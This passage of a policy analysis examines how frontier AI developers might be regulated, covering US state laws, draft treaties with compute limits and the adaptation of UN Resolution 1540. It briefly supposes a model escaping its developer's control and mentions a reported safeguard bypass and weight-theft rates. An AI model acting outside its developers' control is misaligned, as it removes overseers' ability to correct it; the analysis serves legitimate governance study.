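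The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. Breaching the reporting or framework duties carries a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened its registration portal, but that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November.

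The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same filing condition. It also requires large developers to hire an auditor with no financial interest in them and to give it unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own published framework. Neither California nor New York had a comparable audit duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois audit and safety framework requirements apply from January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law also requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The states therefore supervise the companies under conditions that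 the companies mostly write themselves.

These laws apply to developers outside the states that passed them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they cover any developer whose models are available to users in those states, which includes effectively every major developer. The federal government's scheme for frontier models is voluntary.

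China controls release more tightly. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, the regulator can delay a service's public release until it is satisfied with the security assessment and filing, so the procedure works much like a licence to publish. The measures exempt companies and laboratories that develop models without offering them to the public in China.

Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger controls. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would forbid developers to release models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in federal testing (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work if the work presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also subject developers to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI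 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan is a true licence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies would need a federal charter to operate and would have to renew it every ten years. Congress itself would approve companies worth $1 billion or more. Jayapal has published an outline, not a bill, and it does not define an "AI company".

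None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for frontier rules in both parties but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain.

### A civilian industry to certify

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) treat frontier AI as an international industry like aviation or shipping. States would agree on minimum safety standards, and each would apply them to its own companies through its own regulator. A new International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could stop selling those states advanced chips.

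This arrangement answers two common objections to international supervision. Domestic regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. Enforcement would not require a new vote each time a state broke the rules, because the import bans would already be in national law and would apply unless states acted together to stop them. Belfield's later proposals would regulate the companies more strictly. Regulators might eventually approve individual training runs in advance, as some already do for rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments, and a company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for such a run.

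The plan's weak point is its trade sanction. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-parties put pressure on the United States because most of its customers were joining. If the United States or China stayed out of an AI agreement, certified states would have to refuse to import a vast range of goods from one of the world's two largest economies, and many would probably be unwilling. Trager and colleagues also make the whole plan conditional on agreement on minimum standards. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, a company the plan would regulate, though this does not affect the merits of the argument.

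Trager and colleagues define civilian AI as all AI except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They would govern those state systems separately, and they expect progress there to be slower.

### Criminals and terrorists with a capable model

A regulator could supervise every developer well and still miss the person who asks a model for help with a pathogen. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, part of a Brookings collection by American and Chinese participants in a long-running security dialogue, Chan argues that AI gives individuals and small groups abilities that once belonged to large organisations. A few hundred dollars buys access to models that outperform nearly all human programmers. Chan is most worried about biological weapons, because a model can guide a non-expert through obtaining materials and making the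 agent. On this view, the dangerous actors call for suppression because they are hidden and numerous and have no reason to cooperate.

The position also has a political advantage, because the United States and China would find it hard to limit each other's AI companies, but neither wants terrorists to have these tools. Zheng Lefeng, responding to Chan in the same collection, sees this shared interest as a basis for wider non-proliferation duties. Nuclear rules kept weapons from private groups largely by making each government control the institutions, companies and people within its territory. Zheng warns that this method will not transfer directly to AI, because nobody can count and guard copies of software the way they do uranium.

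Chan's remedies, however, depend on the developers. His first proposal is a common set of safety guidelines for deployed models, including limits on what they will output about cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Without common guidelines, criminals would look for whichever country's model had the fewest restrictions. Only the companies can build in those limits, and somebody has to check that they work. His second proposal, to share information about people who have tried to misuse models, also relies on company records. A treaty against AI misuse would therefore need to supervise developers extensively even if it were aimed only at terrorists, much as Resolution 1540 controls goods in lawful hands.

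Focusing on misuse also leaves out harm that involves no malicious user. If a model acts outside its developer's control, police have nobody to arrest for misusing it.

### Training above a limit as an offence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligent AI likely to kill everyone, would end frontier development altogether. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would forbid states and everyone under their jurisdiction to develop artificial superintelligence. It defines this as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can tell in advance which model would be the first, Article IV sets limits by the size of the training run:

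- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is prohibited. For further training of an existing model, the limit is 10²³.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the state must report the run to a new international agency before it starts. The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval, but it can extend that period or deny the run if it does not get enough access to the data.
- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train without oversight.

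Every model that meets New York's definition of a frontier model exceeds the first limit by a factor of at least 100. The draft would therefore turn today's leading developers into offenders unless they stopped. The agency could authorise exceptions, for example for medical technology, by a two-thirds vote of its executive council.

The draft would also require any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. At full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a large secret run on unmonitored chips would be very slow.

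Under Article II, a developer that breaks the limits without the agency's authorisation is also presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a drum of thiodiglycol counts as a weapon or a solvent depending on what its holder intends. The presumption means that governments don't have to prove a developer's intent, which would be hard because a company racing for superintelligence and one building a better translator may run similar code on similar chips. But it would also cover a company that miscounted its operations or trained a large weather model without asking, and Article II provides no way to rebut it.

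A state could apply the limits without the presumption. It could make unauthorised training above 10²⁴ operations an offence in itself, as many countries do with unlicensed possession of explosives, and consider the developer's motive only at sentencing. This would suit criminal courts better, because many legal systems would not let a prosecutor presume that a defendant had the most serious possible intention.

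MIRI's best argument for prohibition is that a single superintelligent system could kill everyone. Supervisory regimes tolerate some leakage. The OPCW visits only a fraction of declared plants each year, and the drug treaties work reasonably well even if an occasional shipment goes missing. If MIRI is right, no leakage would be acceptable, and checks after training could come too late. There is also precedent for outlawing an established industry, since most CFC makers stopped when governments banned production.

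The argument depends on a premise about superintelligence that many researchers and governments do not accept. MIRI describes its numerical limits as guesses that need further study. CFC makers also had substitutes to sell, whereas a company whose main business is frontier AI would lose most of its reason to exist.

A different form of the idea has reached national politics. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing superintelligence. According to a summary quoted by WLRN, this includes systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance". That threshold is much lower than MIRI's, and developers and prosecutors could argue for years about whether a system meets it.

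### Companies bound to their states

Some frontier developers may be too closely tied to their governments to be treated as private actors. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after reports of a way around the models' safeguards. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update reports. The federal scheme for frontier models is voluntary, but the director of the National Security Agency decides how large a model must be to fall under it.

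Governments also control much of what developers need. Licensing records that a congressional committee released in November 2026 showed that the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Belfield expects companies may need help from intelligence agencies to protect their model weights from foreign states. A company that depends on its government for chips, security and permission to serve foreigners has little independence in a crisis.

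These ties are a serious problem for any supervisory duty, which relies on each state to check its own firms honestly. A government has little to gain from letting a chemical company divert thiodiglycol. But if it regards its AI companies as a source of military or economic advantage, it may prefer not to find their breaches, and rival states will assume that it does. A treaty to regulate the AI industry would then need the tools of arms control, in which states promise to limit their own conduct and verify each other's compliance.

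The evidence for this position is mixed, however. Governments also give orders to ordinary companies, and a government that ran Anthropic would not have needed to issue it a directive. Two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump publicly dismissed the idea, so the most prominent developers and their government disagreed openly about policy. Under the general international law of state responsibility, a company's conduct usually counts as the state's only if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Based on what the companies and the government have made public, most commercial training runs do not meet that test.

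Arms control is still needed for work that a state does itself or directs. It would have to exist alongside supervision, because a promise between governments does not specify what a company must record or whom it must admit to its data centre.

### Harder cases

| Actor | Lawful in late 2026? | Duty that fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial developer | Yes | Supervisory | No agreed safety conditions |
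| Open-weight publisher | Yes | Supervisory, before release | No control afterwards |
| Weight thief | No | Suppression | May work for a foreign state |
| Chip smuggler | Not under the exporting country's law | Suppression | Other countries may not object |
| Small unregistered trainer | Usually | None below the threshold; suppression for those who hide above it | The threshold may age quickly |
| State laboratory | Usually | A promise by the state about its own conduct | Secrecy |

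Open-weight publishers let anyone download their model weights. They are as lawful and as easy to find as other developers, but supervision has to take effect before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. New York's definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying or modification, so an open release triggers the public report. The law does much less about what happens after release. If a group downloads an open frontier model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training, it is not a frontier developer on the plain wording of the law, because it has not itself used 10²⁶ operations. MIRI acknowledges in its draft that states cannot stop people from using weights already released, and proposes only to limit large modifications to them.

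A suppression duty fits people who steal model weights, while the developer they steal from remains under supervision. Existing laws on computer crime and trade secrets usually cover the thieves. New York requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but it counts a theft as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. Under that clause, a developer might not have to report the theft of its most capable model until someone was hurt. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, criminal law is of little use and the matter becomes a dispute between states.

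Chip smugglers resemble the cigarette smugglers of the 1990s, except that nearly every state accepts that cigarette taxes should be paid, while export controls on AI chips are mainly a policy of the United States and its partners. A trader who breaks American law to supply a Chinese data centre may break no Chinese law. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the Commerce Department added the Singapore-based data centre company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign parties. Megaspeed faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. That month the department also issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A worldwide duty to suppress chip smuggling would first require states to agree on who may have the chips.

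Small trainers are harder to classify because their status depends on where a government sets the compute threshold. MIRI's draft would require reporting from 10²² operations and New York from 10²⁶, a ten-thousandfold difference, and thousands of harmless projects could fall between the two. New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities and does not require developers with $500 million or less in revenue to register, although they must still report incidents if they train a frontier model. Someone who knowingly trains above the threshold in secret resembles the unlicensed CFC makers, and police or intelligence services would have to find them. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a list of five to ten companies may soon be incomplete.

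Most of the rules do not cover state laboratories. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. New York exempts its own Empire AI consortium and excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. Licences and criminal statutes are of little use when the operator is also the authority that would enforce them. MIRI's draft handles this better than the certification proposal because its limits bind governments as well as companies.

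### How far "mainly lawful industry" holds

The companies that train the most capable models today fit the description of a lawful industry well. They work openly, domestic law already imposes duties on them, and most of the open questions are about what they should have to show and to whom. A duty of suppression fits thieves, smugglers and those who train models in secret, but these groups depend on what the large developers and chip makers produce, so better supervision of those companies would also hinder them. The description of a lawful industry offers little guidance on state programmes.

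A legal ban on training above a fixed size would change the answer at once, since companies would then have to stop or hide. Cheaper training would change it more slowly. If a better algorithm let a small firm match today's leading models on a few dozen chips, regulators would lose the large sites and short list of companies that make supervision practical. Open-weight models raise a similar problem even if training stays expensive. Once a downloaded model is capable enough for what criminals want to do, safeguards on the newest commercial model no longer stop them.

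Governments could also take over the work. Belfield proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily secured sites. The companies might still own shares and employ the engineers, but the partner governments would be responsible for the training runs, so other countries would want commitments from those governments rather than from a regulator.

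## What can an AI agreement borrow from Resolution 1540?

Resolution 1540 is a useful source of rules against weight thieves, chip smugglers and people who train models in secret, but it is much less useful for supervising developers that work openly. The table goes through the resolution's paragraphs in order and shows what each would mean if a drafter replaced the weapons with frontier AI models, and the related materials with model weights and advanced chips.

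| Provision of Resolution 1540 | What it would mean for AI | Does it transfer? | What an AI agreement must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: No state support for non-State actors | No government help for people who steal weights, smuggle chips or train in secret | Partly | Limits on what governments themselves train or steal |
| 2: Prohibitions in national law | Crimes of weight theft, chip smuggling and training without a licence | Yes | The licensing system itself; a duty to surrender or prosecute suspects |
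| 3(a): Accounting and security | Registers of chips; records of who can open or copy the weights | Yes for chips, partly for weights | Ways to detect copying |
| 3(b): Physical protection | Guarded data centres | Yes | Computer security |
| 3(c): Border and police controls | Customs checks on chips; action against brokers | Chips only | Duties on developers and cloud companies to watch for transfers over networks |
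| 3(d): Export, transit and end-user controls | Permits to export chips or send weights abroad | Yes | Rules on renting chips remotely and on publishing weights |
| 4: Committee and national reports | Governments report their AI laws | Partly | Data on individual developers, and a body that can check it |
| 5: Existing treaties unaffected | No AI inspectorate exists to protect | No | A supervisory body |
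| 6: National control lists | Lists of chips and models | Partly | One agreed list, with frequent revision |
| 7: Assistance | Help with drafting laws, customs work and model testing | Yes | Money and trained staff |
| 8: Promoting treaties, informing industry | Briefings for developers, chip makers and cloud companies | Partly | Binding conditions on developers |
| 9–10: Dialogue and action against trafficking | Shared warnings about smuggled chips and stolen weights | Yes | Agreement on who may have the chips |
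| 11–12: Further Council decisions | Later changes to the rules | Partly | A faster way to change thresholds |

### Crimes, chips and copies

Criminal prohibitions transfer to AI most easily when the conduct is wrong whoever does it. Nobody has a lawful business reason to steal a developer's weights, so a parliament can outlaw the theft without first deciding how developers should behave. Chip smuggling and unlicensed training are crimes only where a government has already decided who may have the chips or train the models. A version of paragraph 2 for AI could therefore support a licensing system but not replace one. Its ban on assistance and financing would also be useful, because a large secret training run would need a building, a power supply and probably an investor.

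Paragraph 3's duties of accounting and physical protection suit chips well. Advanced chips are expensive objects with serial numbers, so an official can check those in a data centre against a register and find out whether 200 of its 20,000 are missing.

Weights are different because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, has two terabytes of weights. A thief could fit them on one portable drive, or send them abroad in less than four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. Missing tonnes at a thiodiglycol plant leave a gap in the mass balance, but an AI developer that counted its files after a theft could find every authorised copy in place.

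Accounting for weights therefore requires recording who opened them, which machines received copies and how much data left the building. A developer can also slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one gigabyte an hour, sending the same two terabytes would take 83 days, which would give security staff time to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from copying the weights to a portable drive, so the developer would still need locks and guards.

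Chip controls do less to stop someone who steals a model than someone who trains one in secret. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored are too slow for a large training run. But together they have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to run the trillion-parameter model if the thief compresses it to one byte per parameter. A government would therefore have to protect the weights even if it controlled chips perfectly.

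An AI agreement can also borrow export controls, but they must cover access to chips and the transfer of model weights over a network, as well as physical shipments. A foreign company can rent chips in a data centre abroad without any chip crossing a border. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled exports of unpublished weights for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but it announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

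The offer of assistance in paragraph 7 is perhaps the least controversial provision to copy. A country on a smuggling route needs customs officers who can recognise a controlled server, and few governments have staff who can test a frontier model. Even the US government, which opposes international regulation of AI, accepts this kind of help. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that it should focus on sharing best practices to build countries' capacity, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express.

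### Why a licensed developer drops out

Resolution 1540's definition of a non-State actor excludes companies acting under a state's lawful authority. The bans therefore do not cover a developer's government-licensed work, even if that developer holds the most dangerous model in the country.

This does little harm in the original resolution, because hardly any private company has a government's permission to handle a nuclear weapon, and other rules already cover companies that handle uranium or toxic chemicals. But licensed companies are the main reason for having an AI agreement.

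A copy of Resolution 1540's paragraph 3 would apply to licensed AI developers, because its controls cover goods no matter who holds them. Developers would have to keep track of their model weights, guard them and get permission before sending them abroad. But the copy would have no rules on how large a model they may train, what tests it must pass or when they may release it.

A drafter could delete the words about lawful authority, but the ban would then cover every private developer, licensed or not. That would make the agreement a ban on frontier AI, which most governments have not accepted.

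### Two countries with "appropriate effective" measures

One country might require outside testing of every frontier model and keep the weights on isolated computers, while another might ask developers to publish a security policy of their own choice. Both could report that they had adopted "appropriate effective" measures, and the 1540 Committee's matrix could show an X for each.

A developer that found the first country's rules too expensive could train its model in the second and offer it to customers in the first over the internet on the day it was ready. A nerve agent maker who moved production for the same reason would still have to get the product across borders.

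Vague wording has one advantage for AI, because exact technical rules written in 2026 could be obsolete by 2028. But Resolution 1540 can be vague about chemicals because the Chemical Weapons Convention supplies exact quantities. An AI agreement would need its own minimum standard, probably in an annex that the parties could revise without renegotiating the whole text.

### Nothing underneath the controls

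The OPCW's inspections of thiodiglycol plants and the IAEA's checks on nuclear material do not depend on Resolution 1540 and would continue if the Security Council repealed it, but no international body inspects frontier AI developers.

Biological weapons are the closest comparison, since they also have no inspectorate. But even they are covered by a treaty, in force since 1975, that defines what states have given up. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no inspectors.

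The UN now has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives governments a common body of evidence, and a Global Dialogue where they can discuss policy. Neither supervises companies. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems, methods to verify risks, and "credible and independent oversight". An AI version of Resolution 1540 would need these to exist already, but Guterres was still asking governments to create them.

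### A 1540-style clause and four actors

A clause that followed the resolution closely might read, in paraphrase:

> Every state must adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws that prohibit any non-State actor from training, acquiring, possessing or transferring a frontier AI model. It must also maintain appropriate effective measures to account for and secure such models. A non-State actor is a person or organisation not acting under the lawful authority of any state.

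Suppose a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the country licenses each frontier training run. A developer has a licence for up to 5 × 10²⁶ operations but reaches 6 × 10²⁶. If the licence gives lawful authority to the company as a whole, the ban does not apply to it. If the licence gives authority only up to the limit, the company became a non-State actor partway through the run, and the state must treat it as it would treat a smuggler. Neither result suits an overrun that may have begun with a hardware failure and a restart. The clause also does not require the developer to report the overrun, so officials may never learn of it.

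An unlicensed trainer in the same country clearly breaks the ban, as the drafters would want. But if the trainer moves to a country with no licensing law, the result depends on the meaning of "lawful authority". On the strict reading, the clause outlaws everyone who trains a frontier model there, including companies that would have been willing to apply for a licence, while on the looser reading it outlaws nobody.

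Someone who steals model weights alone or for a criminal gang is also an easy case, because the clause bans acquiring and possessing a model. A hacker who works for a foreign intelligence service is a harder case, because the definition refers to the authority of "any" state, and the hacker could claim to have acted under the foreign government's authority. The wording copied from Resolution 1540 does not settle whether that authority was lawful.

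An open-weight publisher with a licence to train can probably release its model, because the clause has no separate rule on publication. Everyone who downloads the model then possesses it, mostly without authority from any state. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the UN Security Council in December 2024 that Meta's open Llama models had been downloaded 650 million times since mid-2023 (UN Security Council, 2024). Those models fell below the threshold in this example, but a ban on possessing a similarly popular model above it would make offenders of a great many students and small businesses.

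A better clause would drop the term "non-State actor" and begin with the licence:

1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence from the state where the training takes place. The licence sets a maximum scale, and every state must impose at least the security and testing conditions in an agreed annex.
2. A licensed developer remains under supervision for as long as it holds the model. It must notify the regulator before it exceeds the maximum, and it may not continue without permission.
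3. Publishing the weights requires separate approval. Possessing lawfully published weights is not an offence.
4. Every state must make it a crime to train without a licence, conceal the scale of a run, steal weights or knowingly receive stolen ones, whoever the offender is working for.
5. No government may steal weights or direct others to steal them, and its own training runs are subject to limits that the parties agree separately.

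Under this version, the developer that expects to reach 6 × 10²⁶ operations must tell the regulator before it passes 5 × 10²⁶. The regulator can extend the licence, ask for more tests first, or refuse. A company that miscounts may have to pay a fine, but managers who conceal the overrun commit a crime. The company stays under supervision in either case.

Training an AI model without a license is a crime in every country that has joined the agreement, and a member government that has no licensing law is in breach. An unlicensed developer could still go to a country that has not joined, so the main attraction of a Security Council resolution is that it would bind every UN member.

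The hacker is now liable even if a government ordered the hack. That government is unlikely to hand the hacker over, so the practical gain is mostly diplomatic. No general treaty bans espionage, but the victim's government can now accuse the other government of breaking a specific promise.

The publisher of an open-weight model has to wait for approval, and people who download the model do not risk prosecution. The fix is weakest for these models, because the regulator cannot undo a release, and a group that later removes the model's safeguards falls far below the licensing threshold. Governments could criminalise using the altered model to harm people, but they would have to catch the users one by one.

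### Proposals to extend Resolution 1540 to AI

*New technologies and AI* (Punzi 2024) argues that the Council should widen Resolution 1540 to cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, and should issue guidelines on how states are to carry out the new provisions. The existing text already covers an autonomous drone built to spray a nerve agent, because it defines means of delivery as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In resolutions of 2016 and 2022, the Council also expressed concern that non-State actors could exploit rapid advances in science and technology.

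The bans in paragraph 2 of Resolution 1540 leave out dual-use technologies, but paragraph 3 covers related materials, many of which have ordinary civil uses. Punzi overlooks these materials in arguing that there is an important gap because dual-use technologies "seem to be excluded" from the resolution. If a government put a model on its national control list because it could help design a biological weapon, paragraph 3 would arguably already require controls on that model. The gap is that the resolution doesn't require any government to list it.

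Paragraph 2 also applies to a terrorist who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, because it bans developing such a weapon by any method. A new ban on using AI for this purpose would add little unless it also required developers to test their models and restrict the models' outputs.

Punzi goes further, suggesting that generative AI could itself become a weapon of mass destruction, partly through disinformation that destabilises societies. If the Council adopted that view and left paragraph 2 unchanged, states would have to forbid any non-State actor to develop or possess a text generator. Her formal recommendation is more modest, and the help that AI might give to weapon makers is a better basis for it. But her evidence on that danger is dated, since she cites a late 2023 rating in which OpenAI put the risk of AI-assisted weapons as low. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic named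 misuse of AI, including for biological weapons, as one of two risks grave enough to concern the Security Council.

Nicolini's *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* focuses more on armed drones, loitering munitions (which circle over an area until they find a target) and automated surveillance, with the conflict in Libya as its case study. She argues that these weapons form a new class that the resolution does not cover, and proposes either amending it or adopting a separate resolution on emerging technologies. Both options would involve closer work with private companies, better monitoring and new definitions of threats. She also points out that models, unlike nuclear material, can spread around the world at minimal cost, and that non-State groups can get AI-enabled drones far more easily than nuclear or chemical weapons.

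Her reading of the text is mostly right. A drone that carries ordinary explosives is not a means of delivery under Resolution 1540, however intelligent its software. But a non-proliferation resolution may not be the right way to control such drones. Armies use the same drones lawfully, and much of the hardware is on sale in shops, so a ban on possession by private groups would be hard to define. Paragraph 1 might be a better model, since a government can give an armed group more advanced drones than it could buy for itself.

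Nicolini sets aside AI's possible help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which is Punzi's main subject. The two proposals therefore overlap less than their titles suggest, but both focus on weapons and people who misuse technology. Neither would limit the size of training runs or require licences for them. A developer that lost control of a model during testing, with no terrorist involved and no weapon built, could comply fully with either proposal.

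### What the Council has done about AI

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, at Britain's initiative. CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023) reports that the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, warned that AI could help both states and non-state actors to seek weapons of mass destruction. China's ambassador accused unnamed developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" to hold back others' technology. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) recounts that the United States convened a second formal meeting in December 2024. South Korea chaired an open debate in September 2025.

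On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece committed in a joint statement to keep following what AI means for the Security Council's mandate. According to the Stimson Center, the statement took no position on AI governance, and its careful wording reflected disagreement about whether the Council should have any role in it.

France went further on 23 September 2026, when it chaired the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises France's argument that the Council has a mandate to deal with AI because the technology makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This reasoning is close to the justification for Resolution 1540,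 but it fits misuse better than it fits a model that escapes its developer's control.

The invited speakers asked for more than criminal law. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for licensing of frontier AI. Amodei suggested that countries begin with "narrow" agreements that every government could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (dpa-AFX, 2026) adds that he asked for common standards for testing models. The narrow agreements could fit into a resolution like 1540, but the testing standards would need the kind of supervisory system that 1540 lacks.

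The Council has been more comfortable treating AI as a tool of terrorists. In February 2026 the UN's acting counter-terrorism chief told members that Islamic State and other groups were using AI for recruitment (United Nations, *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*). On 11 September, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks, including on the wording about new technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026). Such statements do not require states to pass laws, so members were having difficulty even with non-binding language.

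Latvia convened another open debate on 24 November 2026, where India's ambassador called misuse of new technologies by terrorists and non-State actors "a matter of grave concern" (ETV Bharat, *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026). Published accounts of these meetings from 2023 through November 2026 describe speeches and proposals but no binding resolution on AI developers.

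### Speed, reach and the veto

The Security Council is appealing because it can act quickly and bind every country. It adopted Resolution 1540 about seven months after President Bush asked for it, and no country could avoid the duties by declining to sign. But a resolution needs at least nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain, and the United States was the main sponsor of Resolution 1540 in 2004.

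The US government has since firmly opposed international control of AI. At the September 2025 debate, Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). In February 2026, he told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He repeated the objection to the Council in September 2026 and urged each country to legislate for its own people (News, *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence*, 2026).

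These statements almost certainly rule out an international licensing agency for now. They may leave a little room for a resolution that, like Resolution 1540, requires countries to pass their own laws. A worldwide duty to punish the theft of model weights would protect American companies, and Washington might support it if no new agency came with it. But a Chapter VII resolution is still an order from an international body, and the administration might object to the precedent even if it liked the rule.

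China has called for closer international cooperation and for legal regulation of technology companies. It also told the Council that certain major powers were seeking "digital hegemony" by using monopoly to keep their technological lead (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*). It would have strong reason to veto a duty to suppress chip smuggling, because the most important controls on AI chips restrict sales to China. The United States can therefore block the supervisory half of an AI agreement, and China can block an important part of the suppression half.

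Russia could block either. Its representative said in September that states should decide on controls at national level and that any dialogue should proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua, in Chinese). The United States and Russia have both opposed General Assembly resolutions on the military use of AI (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*), and they would be unlikely to let the Council regulate their own military programmes.

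The objection that fifteen governments should not legislate for the rest would be at least as strong as it was in 2004. The permanent members most able to shape an AI resolution are also home to the leading developers, so other countries could suspect them of protecting a commercial lead. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped to negotiate the Global Digital Compact of 2024, told Mark Leon Goldberg in an interview that some developing countries had similar suspicions. They asked whether talk of AI safety was a way to deny them access, and compared it with nuclear non-proliferation.

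A vote in November 2026 suggests that many governments still care about access to AI. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, says the text opposes monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and calls for wider access for developing nations. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Countries had many reasons for their votes, and Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. Still, the 79 governments that backed the text would probably resist a Security Council resolution that restricted chips and models but offered them nothing in return.

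A narrow resolution has the best chance of being adopted. It might require every state to criminalise weight theft and the use of AI to make biological weapons, and offer help to governments that lack the laws or expertise. The United States and China agreed on a limited arrangement for AI incidents in September 2026, so they can cooperate where both see a danger. Rules for licensed developers would have to come from a treaty or agreements among smaller groups of states. No government could veto those, but the United States and China, which have the most important developers, could decline to join.

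## Would the chemical-industry model work for AI developers?

Governments could supervise AI training sites much as they supervise chemical plants, because a large training run needs thousands of chips that inspectors can count. Supervising the models would be harder, because a model's size is a poor guide to its dangers and people can alter or copy a model after an inspection. The table pairs the main parts of the chemical system with the AI measures that could serve the same purpose.

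| Part of the system | For chemicals | For AI | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of what the rules cover | Named chemicals in three schedules, and other organic chemicals | Advanced chips, data centres and training runs; perhaps dangerous capabilities | Yes for hardware, not for capabilities |
| Thresholds | Kilograms or tonnes a year | Number of chips; operations used in training | Yes, but the figures age quickly |
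| Declarations | Past and planned production | Chips held; past and planned training runs; test results | Yes |
| Inspection | Plant visits and a mass balance | Chip counts, checks on what the chips did, tests of models | Chip counts yes, the rest partly |
| Confidentiality | Managed access; ranges instead of exact figures | Tests on secure hardware that hides the weights | Partly |
| Revision | Changes to technical annexes | The same, but far more often | A procedure exists, but it is slow |

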